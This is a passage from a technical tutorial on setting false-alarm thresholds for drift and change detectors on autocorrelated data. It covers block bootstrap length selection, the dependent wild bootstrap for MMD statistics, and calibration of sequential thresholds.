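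Very long blocks also bring back a downward bias in the variance estimate. *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap* (Nordman and Lahiri, 2014) proves that the estimate falls short by a further fraction L/n of the long-run variance. The bootstrap measures how far block means lie from the mean of the whole record, and a long block makes up so much of the record that its mean is closer to the overall mean. If one block spans the whole record, the two means are equal and the estimated variance is zero. With blocks of 500 readings, the shortfall is 5% for a record of 10,000 readings and 25% for a record of 2,000.

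### Fixed or random lengths

Nordman showed that the stationary bootstrap's estimate has the same variance, to first order, as one based on fixed, non-overlapping blocks. Statisticians used to consider the stationary bootstrap markedly less precise than its rivals. Lahiri's 1999 analysis had put its variance at more than twice that of the fixed-block estimate, and the extra randomness of the block lengths seemed to explain why. Nordman traces the discrepancy to what appears to be a sign error in Lahiri's proof.

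Overlapping fixed-length blocks still give a more accurate estimate than the stationary bootstrap. The variance of the estimate is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For long blocks of length L, this sum is about L/3 for overlapping blocks, whose weights decline linearly, and L/2 for the stationary bootstrap, whose weights decline geometrically. At equal block length, the stationary bootstrap therefore has 3/2 times the variance. If each method uses its own best block length, the mean squared error of overlapping blocks is about 76% of that of the stationary bootstrap.

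The difference was smaller in the simulations in *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (Patton, Politis and White, 2009). For AR(1) series with φ = 0.7, the ratio was 87% with 200 readings and 82% with 800. For a sensor with positive autocorrelation, the choice between the two methods matters much less than the block length.

### The Politis–White rule

Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, choose the length that minimises the mean squared error of the estimated long-run variance, which is approximately

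MSE = G²/L² + D × L/n.

The first term is the squared bias from cutting the dependence. The second is the variance that comes from having few blocks. Write g for the long-run variance. Then D is 2g² for the stationary bootstrap and 4g²/3 for the circular and moving block bootstraps. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives

L = (2G²/D)^(1/3) × n^(1/3).

For the stationary bootstrap this simplifies to (G/g)^(2/3) × n^(1/3), and for fixed blocks it is (3/2)^(1/3) ≈ 1.14 times as long.

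For an AR(1) series, G/g = 2φ/(1 − φ²), which is 9.47 when φ = 0.9. With n = 10,000, the stationary bootstrap should therefore have a mean block length of 9.47^(2/3) × 10,000^(1/3) ≈ 96 readings, and fixed blocks should be about 110 readings long. Politis and White took the stationary bootstrap's D from Lahiri's analysis for their 2004 formula, and Patton and colleagues corrected it after Nordman's result. A program that still uses the 2004 formula would return about 75 for this series.

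The optimal block length grows with the cube root of the record length, so it doubles only when the record becomes eight times as long. At the recommended lengths, both methods have an average false alarm rate of about 6.1% on this series. The operator would need roughly 80,000 reference readings to halve the excess over 5%.

The operator has to estimate G and g from the data. Politis and White find the lag m beyond which the estimated autocorrelations are negligible, meaning that at least the next five lie within ±2√(log₁₀ n / n). They then sum the autocovariances, with full weight up to lag m and weights that decline from there to zero at lag 2m.

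The cutoff m can be sensitive to small changes in the rule. For a series with φ = 0.3 and 500 readings, Politis and White found m = 6. Requiring six negligible autocorrelations in a row instead of five gave m = 12, while a slightly wider band gave m = 1. They advise looking at the plot and preferring a small m in such cases. Strong dependence makes the problem worse. With φ = 0.9 and n = 10,000, the band is ±0.04, and the true autocorrelation drops below 0.04 at lag 31. But the estimates at long lags have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so they can fall outside the band by chance at lags well beyond 31.

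Patton and colleagues tested the whole procedure on 1,000 simulated series per setting. They write that the average selected length was within 10% of the optimum, though their results range from 86% to 114% of it. Individual selections varied more. For φ = 0.7, their standard deviation was about a third of the optimal length with 200 readings and a quarter with 800. Moderate errors in the length do little harm, and erring on the long side is safer, because the mean squared error rises by 42% when the optimal length is doubled and by 67% when it is halved.

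### From a variance to a threshold

The Politis–White rule gives the optimal block length for estimating the variance of a mean, but a threshold is a quantile in the tail of a statistic's distribution. For the mean of a long window the two are closely related, because the threshold is a multiple of the standard deviation. Even then, the rule weights overestimates and underestimates of the variance equally, although only underestimates cause extra false alarms. The relative error in the false-alarm rate also grows further out in the tail. With a mean block length of 96, a nominal rate of 5% becomes 6.1%, which is about a fifth too high, while a nominal rate of 0.1% becomes 0.17%, about 70% too high.

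For other targets, even the growth rate of the best block length can change. Nordman and Lahiri note that the best length usually grows with the fourth root of n when the bootstrap estimates the distribution function of a standardised statistic. The constants depend on the series in complicated ways, so Nordman and Lahiri don't consider the Politis–White rule directly usable in that case.

Nordman and Lahiri study two general alternatives to the Politis–White rule. The first, by Hall, Horowitz and Jing (1995), tries candidate lengths on short stretches of the record. It compares each result with an estimate from the full record, picks the length with the smallest average squared difference, and scales it up to the full sample size. The second estimates the bias and variance of the bootstrap separately. When the target is a variance, the relative error of the selected length shrinks as n^(−1/6)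 for the first method, n^(−2/7) for the second and n^(−1/3) for the Politis–White rule. Halving the error therefore takes 64, about 11 and 8 times as much data, respectively. Nordman and Lahiri suspect that the second method also beats the first for quantiles, but do not prove it.

For a KS statistic, the operator can apply the rule to the series that the statistic uses, which records whether each reading lies below x, but different values of x give different lengths. Records with several features also give more than one length. The R program by Patton, Parmeter and Racine (2008) returns a pair of lengths for each feature, but resampling whole records requires a single length.

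Suppose three features have φ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, and the reference record has 10,000 readings. For the stationary bootstrap, the rule gives mean block lengths of 26, 96 and 156. If the operator uses 26 for all three, a nominal 5% test of the third feature's mean raises false alarms 14% of the time. If the operator uses 156 for all three, the first feature's variance estimate has a standard deviation of 18% instead of 7%, but almost no bias. The longest length is therefore the sensible default. If the detector monitors one combination of features, such as the average of two sensors, the operator can apply the rule to that combination.

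*Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses a different method to choose a common block length for many observing stations. For each candidate length, the algorithm resamples every station's series and measures how far the autocorrelations of the resamples lie from the original ones, up to a chosen maximum lag. It averages the squared errors over lags and stations and picks the "knee" of the resulting curve, beyond which longer blocks reduce the error only slightly. The method is easy to understand and needs no formula for G. But the chosen length depends on the maximum lag, and a good match at each lag does not guarantee an accurate sum over all lags.

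### Counting alarms on clean data

A block length that suits an ideal series may not suit the operator's data, so he should test the finished detector. He splits the clean record by time, uses the earlier part to set the threshold, and keeps the later part out of every decision, including the choice of block length. He then runs the detector over the later part exactly as it will run in service and counts the alarms. (This assumes that nobody has tampered with the record. The section on log streams deals with contaminated reference data.)

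The alarm count should come with an interval, which is wide when there are few windows. Five alarms in 100 independent windows are compatible with any rate from 1.6% to 11.3%. Estimating a rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 windows, or 21 months at 500 readings per window and one reading a minute. If there are no alarms in N independent windows, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N.

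Alarms on real data also tend to cluster, because a hot week or a busy month affects many windows. Suppose a detector with a target alarm rate of 5% raises 45 alarms in 600 windows, a rate of 7.5%. If the windows were independent, the 95% interval would run from 5.4% to 9.6%, and the operator would conclude that the threshold is too low. To allow for clustering, the operator can count the alarms in 30 consecutive groups of 20 windows. If alarms were independent, these counts would have a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the actual standard deviation is 2.0, an interval based on the 30 counts runs from 3.8% to 11.2%, which includes the 5% target. The groups must be long enough for their counts to be nearly independent.

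Simulation avoids the shortage of data. The operator fits a time-series model to the reference record and uses it to generate 2,000 artificial pairs of a reference record and a test window. For each pair, the operator repeats the whole procedure, including the automatic choice of block length, and records whether the detector raises an alarm. Because the runs are independent, 2,000 of them are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate near 5% to within one percentage point. This rate is an average over reference records, whereas the held-out data test the specific threshold in use. The simulation also leaves out any features of the data that the model lacks, so it is worth repeating with stronger dependence than the fitted model has.

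Nishikawa, Takahashi and Takahashi (2021), in *Stationary Bootstrap*, tested the stationary bootstrap in this way on simulations of the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. They established the true values from 10,000 independent runs, then checked how often nominal 68% intervals, each computed from a single series, contained them. For long series, the proportion came close to 68% for all three quantities studied. It approached 68% most slowly for the magnetic susceptibility, whose estimates have a strongly asymmetric distribution in short series. Operators should therefore run the check with the statistic they will use, because a good result for the mean does not guarantee one for MMD.

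A low alarm count doesn't show that a detector works, because a threshold that is far too high also produces few alarms. The operator can add a shift of known size to some held-out windows and measure how often the detector finds it. If the operator changes the block length after seeing the results, the next check needs another unused stretch of data.

### When the reference data are not stationary

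A daily cycle can make the threshold too high or too low, depending on the window. Suppose a sensor reports once a minute and its readings combine the AR(1) series with φ = 0.9 and a daily cycle of equal variance. If the test window covers exactly one day, the cycle cancels out of the window mean. It doesn't cancel in a bootstrap with 100-minute blocks, because a resampled day may contain more afternoon blocks than night blocks, so the threshold is about two and a half times as high as it should be.

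With a 500-minute window, the same bootstrap puts the alarm threshold for the window mean at 0.94σ from the reference mean. Real windows centred on the warmest time of day have means 1.15σ above the reference on average, and about 86% of them raise an alarm. Signs of a daily cycle are autocorrelations that peak again at a lag of one day and alarms that come at the same hour each day. Weekly cycles produce a similar peak at a lag of seven days, and alarms that recur at the same point in the week. They are harder to remove because a four-week record contains only four Mondays, so a weekly profile estimated from it is noisy. One way round this is to use windows matched to the week, as described in the section on sensor streams.

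A trend makes the threshold too high but still causes alarms. If the mean rises steadily by one σ over 10,000 reference readings, blocks from the beginning and the end have different levels, and the bootstrap treats the difference as random variation. For a 500-reading window and blocks of 100, this makes the threshold about 17% too high. But the next window lies about 0.52σ above the reference mean and raises an alarm roughly two times in three, and as the trend continues, every window eventually does. On held-out data, the alarms become more frequent over time, and nearly all are for shifts in the same direction.

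Long memory is harder to handle because no block length can account for it. If the autocorrelation at lag k falls only as k^(−0.4), its sum is infinite, so there is no finite long-run variance to estimate. A window ten times as long then reduces the variance of the mean by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. To check for long memory, the operator can compute the variance of block means at increasing block lengths and multiply each variance by its block length. The product levels off near the long-run variance under weak dependence but keeps rising under long memory.

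The product may also keep rising for other reasons. Katsouris (2023) notes in *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* that researchers have traditionally modelled such slowly decaying autocorrelation with unit roots, regime switching or structural breaks. (A series with a unit root, such as a random walk, does not revert to a fixed mean.) The autocorrelations alone may not show which model is right, and the remedies differ.

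Regime changes are the easiest of these to handle. Barigozzi and colleagues model a series as piecewise stationary, meaning it is approximately stationary between change points and its mean or covariance structure differs between segments. They note that a long record may well contain several such changes. If a pump switches between two speeds many times during the reference period, the mixture of regimes is stable, and blocks longer than a typical stretch at one speed can reproduce it. If the pump switched only once, the pooled record describes neither speed well, and the operator should keep a separate reference for each.

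He can look for such a change by computing a separate threshold from each half of the record. With 10,000 readings and blocks of 100, sampling error alone makes the two thresholds differ by about 12% (one standard deviation), so a difference well above 25% suggests that the halves follow different rules. Alarms on held-out data that begin on a particular date and then persist also suggest such a change.

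A reference record can also be stationary but too short. In simulations by Patton and colleagues with φ = 0.7 and 200 readings, the estimated long-run variance averaged 69% of the true value for the stationary bootstrap and 74% for the circular one. With 800 readings, the averages were 82% and 85%. A threshold based on the 69% figure has a false alarm rate of about 10%. Romano and Wolf (2002), in *Improved Nonparametric Confidence Intervals in Time Series Regressions*, describe similar "notorious coverage problems" when dependence is noticeable and samples are small to moderate. They suggest a studentized block bootstrap, which divides the statistic by its own estimated standard error in the real data and in every resample. This can correct part of the error.

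Nishikawa and colleagues recommend checking whether the selected block length grows with the cube root of the sample size. In their tests it did so only once the series was about 1,000 times as long as its correlation time, the time in which the autocorrelation falls by a factor of e. For the sensor with φ = 0.9 the correlation time is 9.5 readings, so 10,000 readings would only just be enough. The operator can make this check by selecting a block length for the first quarter of the record, the first half and the whole. For this sensor the stationary bootstrap lengths should be near 61, 77 and 96. If they double at each step, the record is too short, or it contains a trend, long memory or a change of regime.

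## Thresholds for kernel statistics with the wild bootstrap

The Politis–White rule suits means, which are close to normally distributed in a long window. When nothing has changed, MMD follows a skewed distribution whose shape depends on the kernel, the data and their serial dependence. To estimate this distribution, the dependent wild bootstrap keeps the records in place and multiplies the terms of the statistic by autocorrelated random weights.

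### Degeneracy

A V-statistic of the kind needed here is the average of a function h over all pairs of observations, including each observation paired with itself. To write MMD in this form for two samples of n records each, combine the i-th records of both samples into one observation zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) and set

h(z₁, z₂) = k(x₁, x₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(y₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂).

The estimate of MMD² given earlier is the average of h over all n² pairs. The statistic is degenerate if, for every fixed z₁, h averages to zero over an independent z₂. This holds when both samples have the same distribution, because the record x₁ is then on average as similar to a new x₂ as to a new y₂. The first two terms of h therefore cancel on average, and the last two cancel in the same way.

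In an ordinary average, the separate effects of single records add up to a normal error of order 1/√n. In a degenerate statistic these effects vanish, leaving only interactions between pairs, which are of order 1/n. For example, with the kernel k(x, y) = xy, MMD² is the squared difference between the two sample means. The difference is roughly normal around zero, so its square follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the operator set the threshold from a normal curve with the same mean and variance, the false alarm rate would be 6.8% for a nominal 5% test and 2.1% for a nominal 0.1% test.

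Other kernels compare many features of the distributions at once. Mathematically, h(z₁, z₂) is a sum of terms λⱼφⱼ(z₁)φⱼ(z₂), where each function φⱼ averages to zero when nothing has changed and λⱼ is its weight. It follows that

n × MMD² = Σ λⱼ × [(φⱼ(z₁) + … + φⱼ(zₙ))/√n]².

Each bracket is approximately normal, and its variance is the long-run variance of φⱼ. For independent records, the squared brackets are independent chi-squared variables. Serial dependence scales them by different amounts and makes them correlated. Chwialkowski and colleagues therefore describe the limit as an infinite weighted sum of dependent chi-squared variables, and they simulate it because no usable formula exists.

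Degeneracy can also make a bootstrap fail. Suppose the operator resamples the reference data and the test window separately, each from its own observations. With the kernel xy, the resampled differences in means scatter around the observed difference, not around zero. At least about half of their squares exceed the observed square, so the 95% quantile always lies above it and the detector never raises an alarm. The block algorithm described earlier avoids this by drawing both samples from one source, and the wild bootstrap does so by using weights with mean zero.

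### Generating the weights

*Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) credits the dependent wild bootstrap to Shao (2010), who designed it mainly for means and similar linear statistics. Leucht and Neumann (2013) extended it to degenerate statistics. For two samples of equal size, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute h for all pairs of observations, and from these values n × MMD².
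2. Choose a length parameter l and generate weights by Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) εₜ, where the starting value and all the εₜ are independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply each h(zᵢ, zⱼ) by WᵢWⱼ, add up the products and divide by n.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new weights, for example 999 times, and take the 950th smallest result as the 5% threshold.

Suppose the kernel is xy and there are four pairs, whose differences xᵢ − yᵢ are 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3. Their sum is 0.8, so n × MMD² = 0.8²/4 = 0.16. If the weights are 1.2, 0.9, −0.2 and −0.5, the weighted sum is 1.15 and the reweighted statistic is 1.15²/4 = 0.33.

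Each weight has variance 1, and weights k steps apart have correlation e^(−k/l). With l = 20, neighbouring weights have a correlation of 0.95, so a warm spell remains a run of similar values, though it may shrink or change sign. Weights 60 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.05. The weights therefore multiply the autocovariance at lag k, γₖ, by e^(−k/l). The stationary bootstrap with a mean block length of l multiplies it by almost exactly the same factor. For φ = 0.9 and l = 20, the wild bootstrap reproduces 68% of the long-run variance, compared with 67% for the stationary bootstrap.

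The Politis–White formula for the stationary bootstrap is therefore a reasonable starting point for l, but n is now the number of records that receive weights. For the sensor with φ = 0.9, a 500-reading window gives a length of about 36, whereas the 10,000-reading reference record gave 96.

### Centred weights and unequal samples

A second version of the procedure subtracts the average of the n weights from each weight before step 3. In the example with four pairs, the average weight is 0.35, and subtracting it lowers the reweighted statistic from 0.33 to 0.19.

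Centring the weights removes any constant difference between the samples from the reweighted statistic, so a real shift does not raise the threshold. But it also removes roughly 2l/n of the ordinary variation, which lowers the threshold when nothing has changed. For two independent windows of 500 readings with φ = 0.9, l = 20 and the kernel xy, a nominal 5% test has an estimated false alarm rate of about 10.5% with uncentred weights and 13% with centred ones, based on the average variance of the reweighted sums. If the mean of one window rises by one σ, the uncentred version detects the shift about 86% of the time and the centred version 98%. Chwialkowski and colleagues also report that uncentred weights approximate the no-change distribution better, while tests with centred weights usually miss fewer real differences.

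When the samples differ in size, the records no longer form pairs. The operator then generates two independent series of weights, U for the n records x and V for the m records y, and centres each series separately. The reweighted statistic is

(1/n²) Σ UᵢUⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ VᵢVⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ UᵢVⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

(The 2014 paper evidently misprints the second term, with a minus sign and the wrong divisor.) Centring is essential here because the two samples have separate weights, so whatever their distributions have in common cancels only if each series of weights sums to zero. In paired data, xᵢ and yᵢ share a weight, so the common part cancels without centring.

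### What the theory assumes

Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that, as the samples grow, the false alarm rate approaches its nominal value and the test eventually detects any fixed difference between the distributions, provided the kernel can tell them apart. The series must be stationary, and their measure of its dependence on the past must fall faster than r^(−6) at a distance of r steps. An AR(1) series meets this condition because its dependence falls geometrically, but a series with long memory does not. The kernel must be bounded and continuous, as the Gaussian kernel is. The length l must grow without limit as the samples grow, but more slowly than the sample size, which does not determine l for a window of 500 readings.

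For samples of unequal size, the proof also assumes that the two series are independent of each other. A test window that directly follows the reference data violates this assumption. The version for equal sizes allows dependence within a pair but requires the series of pairs to be weakly dependent. Adjacent windows violate that too, because the last reading of the first window and the first reading of the second are consecutive in time but belong to the last and first pairs.

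The violation matters little in long windows. With φ = 0.9, the dependence between two adjacent windows reduces the variance of the difference in means by about 1% when each window has 500 readings, and by about 12% when each has 50. Positive autocorrelation makes neighbouring windows more alike, so a threshold computed without accounting for this dependence is slightly too high. The gap suggested earlier for block resampling also helps here.

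### The 2014 experiments

Chwialkowski and colleagues first tested the method on output from a Gibbs sampler, which draws from a joint distribution by updating one variable at a time given the others, so each draw depends on the one before. The target was a two-dimensional normal distribution in which each variable had variance 15.5 and the covariance was 14.5. They kept one draw per pass through both variables, so successive values of each variable had an autocorrelation of about 0.88. Both samples had 500 records and the same distribution. The Gaussian kernel had width 1.7, and l was 20. The table shows how often each nominal 5% test wrongly reported a difference.

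| Test | Independent vs independent | Independent vs Gibbs | Gibbs vs Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 4.0% | 52.8% | 68.0% |
| Wild bootstrap, uncentred weights | 1.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Wild bootstrap, centred weights | 7.0% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Wild bootstrap, separate weights for each sample | 2.5% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

The improvement over the permutation test is large. With only 200 trials per setting, a measured rate near 5% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the results for uncentred weights on Gibbs samples are compatible with the nominal rate. The two centred versions rejected about twice as often as they should.

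The rate of 1.2% on independent data suggests that the good results for uncentred weights may be partly due to errors that cancel. One likely source of error is the pairing of each observation with itself. In the real statistic these terms have a nearly constant sum, but the bootstrap multiplies each of them by Wᵢ². With n = 500 and l = 20, the average of the squared weights has a standard deviation of 28%. This extra variation raises the threshold, while the loss of dependence at long lags lowers it.

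In every trial, every test detected a shift of 2.5 in the mean of one variable. This shift is easier to detect than its size suggests because the distribution is long and narrow, and the mean moves by almost 1.8 standard deviations in the narrow direction.

The second experiment used synthesised sounds with the pitch of treble C. Each period of the sound wave was one record of 20 values. The pattern changed slowly between periods, following an autoregressive process with coefficient 0.8. In the no-change trials, the two samples were independent recordings of the same kind of sound. In the others, one sound had a different spectrum, which a listener would hear as a change in brightness. The sample sizes were unequal, so the test used separate centred weights.

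| Sample sizes | Permutation: false alarms | Wild bootstrap: false alarms | Wild bootstrap: real differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 200 | 97.0% | 14.5% | 60.0% |
| 600 and 400 | 96.5% | 12.0% | 89.8% |
| 900 and 600 | 99.5% | 11.4% | 99.5% |

The permutation test detected every real difference, but this is little evidence of power because the test nearly always rejects. The wild bootstrap's false alarm rate seems to fall as the samples grow, which is expected if centring removes a share 2l/n of the variation. For the smaller sample, that share drops from 20% to 7%. The fall in the false alarm rate from 14.5% to 11.4% could still be chance if each figure comes from only 200 trials. An operator who needs a rate close to 5% should measure it on held-out windows, as described in the previous section, and adjust l or the nominal level.

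### Wild bootstrap or blocks

The wild bootstrap is most useful for MMD and similar statistics when the reference data are about as long as the test window. It creates no artificial joins, and both samples contribute information about the dependence. The wild bootstrap and the block bootstrap can both reuse stored kernel values, which saves a lot of time if comparing two records is slow. Each resample then takes about as long with either method. The wild bootstrap is much faster only than programs that recompute the statistic from scratch for each resample.

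Block resampling is usually better when a long, trusted reference record is available. The wild bootstrap must be recomputed for every test window and, like pooling, lets an intruder who controls the window influence the threshold, even with centred weights. Blocks from a long record are also preferable when the window is short, because l cannot then be both long compared with the dependence and short compared with the window.

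The procedure above does not apply directly to the KS statistic, which is a maximum over all values of x rather than an average over pairs. *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) also points out that the 2014 wild bootstrap method assumes stationary series, so an operator has to deal with daily cycles and trends before using it.

### Searching a record for changes

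McGonigle and Cho (2025), in *Nonparametric data segmentation in multivariate time series via joint characteristic functions*, use the wild bootstrap to search a complete series for changes. Their method, NP-MOJO, slides two adjacent windows along the series and computes a form of MMD between them at each position. It can compare single records (lag 0) or pairs of records ℓ steps apart (lag ℓ), and the pairs reveal changes in dependence. If an AR(1) coefficient switches from 0.5 to −0.5 while the variance stays the same, the statistic peaks at lag 1 but not at lag 0. An operator could use this difference to recognise a valve that has begun to stick.

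For each set of weights, NP-MOJO computes the reweighted statistic at every position and keeps the maximum. The threshold is a high quantile of these maxima, so it covers the whole search. NP-MOJO therefore uses only 499 draws per lag for the entire record, whereas SCAN resamples at every position. In McGonigle and Cho's timings on series of 10,000 readings, NP-MOJO took 2.3 minutes, while E-Divisive, a permutation-based search method, took 70.

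They also simulated 1,000 series of 1,000 readings with no change, aiming for false detections in 10% of series. For an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.7, NP-MOJO reported a change in 12.3% of series at lag 0 and in 17.2% when it combined lags 0, 1 and 2. E-Divisive reported a change in every series. The combined version's rate is higher partly because each lag has its own threshold and can produce a false detection. The combined version was also better at finding real changes. In series with an autocorrelation of 0.4 whose noise switched from a normal to an exponential distribution and back, it found the right number of changes 91% of the time, compared with 81% for lag 0 alone and 7% for E-Divisive.

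McGonigle and Cho recommend l = 1.5 × n^(1/3) and report that moderate changes to it make little difference. But the rule does not adjust for the strength of the dependence. It gives 15 for a series of 1,000 readings and 32 for one of 10,000. At φ = 0.9, these lengths reproduce 61% and 77% of the long-run variance of the mean. Their no-change simulations with a single series only go up to a coefficient of 0.7, so a more persistent sensor needs a longer l and a separate check.

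### Recent kernel tests for dependent data

Three papers from 2026 extend the wild bootstrap to tests of dependence, which do not compare a test window with reference data. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* proves that a wild bootstrap works for testing whether two series are related, under a broad form of weak dependence. *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* uses one to test whether a single series depends on its own past, including in non-linear ways. An operator could run this test on a reference record before relying on an ordinary permutation threshold. *Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Nonstationary Time Series* uses a second-order wild bootstrap for series that are not stationary, because the classical version does not fully capture features beyond those of linear statistics.

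*Resampling-free Inference for Time Series via RKHS Embedding* (Ghoshal and Shao, 2026) tests for a change without a bootstrap. The method sets aside a stretch at each end of the series, for example the first and last 10%, and scores each record in between by its average similarity to the first stretch minus its average similarity to the last. If the distribution changes somewhere in the middle, the mean of these scores changes too, so the test only has to detect a shift in the mean of a single series. It divides the usual statistic for such a shift by a measure of variation computed from partial sums of the same scores. The unknown long-run variance cancels from this ratio, so one published table supplies the threshold for all weakly dependent series, and the operator doesn't have to choose l or a block length.

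On AR(1) series of 200 readings with coefficients of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the new test had false alarm rates between 5.4% and 6.0% at a nominal 5% level. At a coefficient of 0.5, a block bootstrap had a false alarm rate of 7.1% or 10.4%, depending on the block length. The new test took 0.04 seconds, while the block bootstrap took between 500 and about 1,500 seconds, or one to three seconds per resample. That is very slow for 200 readings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the speed of a block bootstrap that reuses stored kernel values.

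One difficulty with using this test for monitoring is that the change must fall between the two stretches at the ends. If a 500-record test window follows 10,000 reference records, a shift at the start of the window affects only the last 4.8% of the combined series. The end stretches would then have to be shorter than 500 records, which leaves little data for learning how the two distributions differ. The operator can shorten the reference data instead, but this gives a less precise picture of normal behaviour.

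## Keeping false alarms rare under continuous monitoring

A detector that runs once an hour with a 5% false alarm rate per test raises 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day on average. An operator who can tolerate only one a month needs a rate of 1/720 per test, or 0.14%. A threshold that far out in the tail is hard to estimate, and the time between false alarms also depends on how correlated consecutive tests are.

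### Thresholds far out in the tail

With B bootstrap draws, as with SCAN's 400 resamples, the false alarm rate cannot go below 1/(B + 1). With 199 draws the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so hourly tests give an average of at least 3.6 false alarms a month. With 719 draws the average rate can be 1/720, or one false alarm a month, but the threshold is then the single largest draw. The actual rate for one stored threshold has a 95% range from about 0.03 to 3.7 times this target, or from one false alarm in three years to one every eight days. Using the 100th largest of 71,999 draws keeps the same target and cuts this random error to about 10%.

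More bootstrap draws remove only the simulation error. A 30-day reference record contains 720 hourly windows. Even if these were independent, on average only one would exceed the correct threshold, and 37% of such records would contain none. The bootstrap compensates for this shortage by recombining blocks of the record. This works well for a mean, which adds up many small contributions, but it cannot produce the effect of a storm that is missing from the record.

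Errors in the estimated variance add to the problem, and they matter more in the tail. If the estimate is 20% too low, a nominal rate of 1/720 for a mean becomes 1/236, or one false alarm every ten days. Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi found a similar failure on independent data in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams Controlling False Alarms*. One of their detectors scores records by their likelihood under a fitted mixture of normal distributions and sets its thresholds by bootstrapping a fairly small training set. On simulated data, it achieved an average run length of 1,000 records but fell short of higher targets.

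### Three ways to state the target

The operator can limit the false alarm rate per test, the probability of any false alarm over a fixed period, or the average run length. If each test has probability α of raising a false alarm, given that none has occurred before, simple formulas link the three:

- average run length = 1/α tests
- probability of a false alarm within t tests = 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ.

For hourly tests they give the following.

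| Rate per test | Average run length | Chance of a false alarm in 30 days | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 20 hours | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/720 | 30 days | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1/14,000 | 1.6 years | 5% | 46% |
| 1/171,000 | 19.5 years | 0.4% | 5% |

With an average run length of one month, the chance of a false alarm in the first month is therefore 63%. An operator who resets the detector on known dates, for example at each monthly retraining, can limit the probability of a false alarm between resets. For a detector that runs indefinitely, the average run length is the more natural target.

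Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the last two targets exclude each other over unlimited time. A detector with a finite expected time to its first false alarm is certain to raise one eventually, because any chance of never raising one would make that expected time infinite. They also warn that a detector with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm in the first hour half the time, and otherwise after 1,439 hours, has an average run length of 720 hours.

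A similar problem arises when the false alarm rate depends on the operator's reference record. Suppose half of all possible records give a rate of 1% per window and half give 9%. The average rate is 5%, but the average run length, meaning the number of windows until a false alarm, is 100 for operators with the first kind of record and only 11 for the others. Across all operators it is about 56 windows, not the 20 that a constant 5% rate would give, and this average hides how often half of them get false alarms. Frittoli and colleagues prove, for independent data in separate windows, that the average run length is 1/α windows if the false alarm rate is α for the given training data, but may be longer if α is only an average over training sets.

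### Alarms that come in clusters

Suppose the sensor with φ = 0.9 reports once a minute, and every hour the detector tests the mean of the last 500 readings. Consecutive windows share 440 readings, and their means have a correlation of about 0.9. If each test has a false alarm rate of 1/720, the detector averages one false alarm per 720 hours. The overlap does not change this average, because the expected number of false alarms is the sum of each test's false alarm probability, even when the tests are dependent.

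But an alarm in one hour often continues into the next, so alarms come in clusters of about two. The average run length therefore roughly doubles, to two months. The number of alarms in any one month also varies more than it would with independent tests.

SCAN divides the permitted probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. If each threshold is accurate, this guarantees that the chance of any false alarm stays within the limit, however the tests depend on one another. When windows overlap, the correction is stricter than necessary, so the detector misses changes that a better threshold would catch.

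### Thresholds that allow for the tests already passed

Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, compute thresholds for a window of W records that moves forward by one record at a time. After a window passes its first test, the next window contains W − 1 of the same records and is likely to pass too. With an unchanged threshold, the probability of a false alarm is therefore α at the first test and lower afterwards. They instead choose a threshold hₜ for each test such that

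P(Sₜ > hₜ, given no earlier alarm) = α,

where Sₜ is the test statistic at time t. The time to the first false alarm then has a geometric distribution, and the formulas that link the three targets hold exactly. The detector is also memoryless: a year without alarms makes a false alarm tomorrow neither more nor less likely.

They find the thresholds by simulation.

1. Draw 2W − 1 records at random from the reference data to serve as a short stream, and use the remaining records as the reference sample.
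2. Move the window along the stream and compute the W successive statistics.
3. Repeat this B times. Set the first threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the first statistics.
4. Discard the streams that exceeded it, set the second threshold from the second statistics of the remaining streams, and continue in the same way.

The detector uses the last of these W thresholds from then on. Cobb and colleagues argue that the threshold stops changing once every record in the window has been through as many tests as possible. This is only approximately true, because earlier tests still influence the threshold indirectly through the records they shared with later ones. The error appears small in the simulations. With 1,000 reference records, windows of 25 and target run lengths from 128 to 1,024, the average run lengths were within about 1% of the target, while two earlier methods were typically off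 by 15 to 25%.

The 1% figure is an average over 100 reference sets, and a single detector can be further from its target. With a target of 1,024 and 25,000 simulated streams, only about 24 streams exceed each threshold, so simulation error alone changes the rate by about 20%.

In a larger test, Cobb and colleagues monitored tissue scans from three hospitals with MMD and aimed for an average run length of 5,000 scans. The actual average was 4,949. When the scans came from a fourth hospital instead, the detector raised an alarm after 53 scans on average. MMD is practical at this scale because the detector updates stored sums of kernel values, so the work per new scan grows linearly with the number of reference scans rather than quadratically.

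All of this assumes independent records. Drawing the short streams one record at a time destroys serial dependence, as shuffling does, so the thresholds would be far too low for an autocorrelated sensor.

### Threshold functions for dependent data

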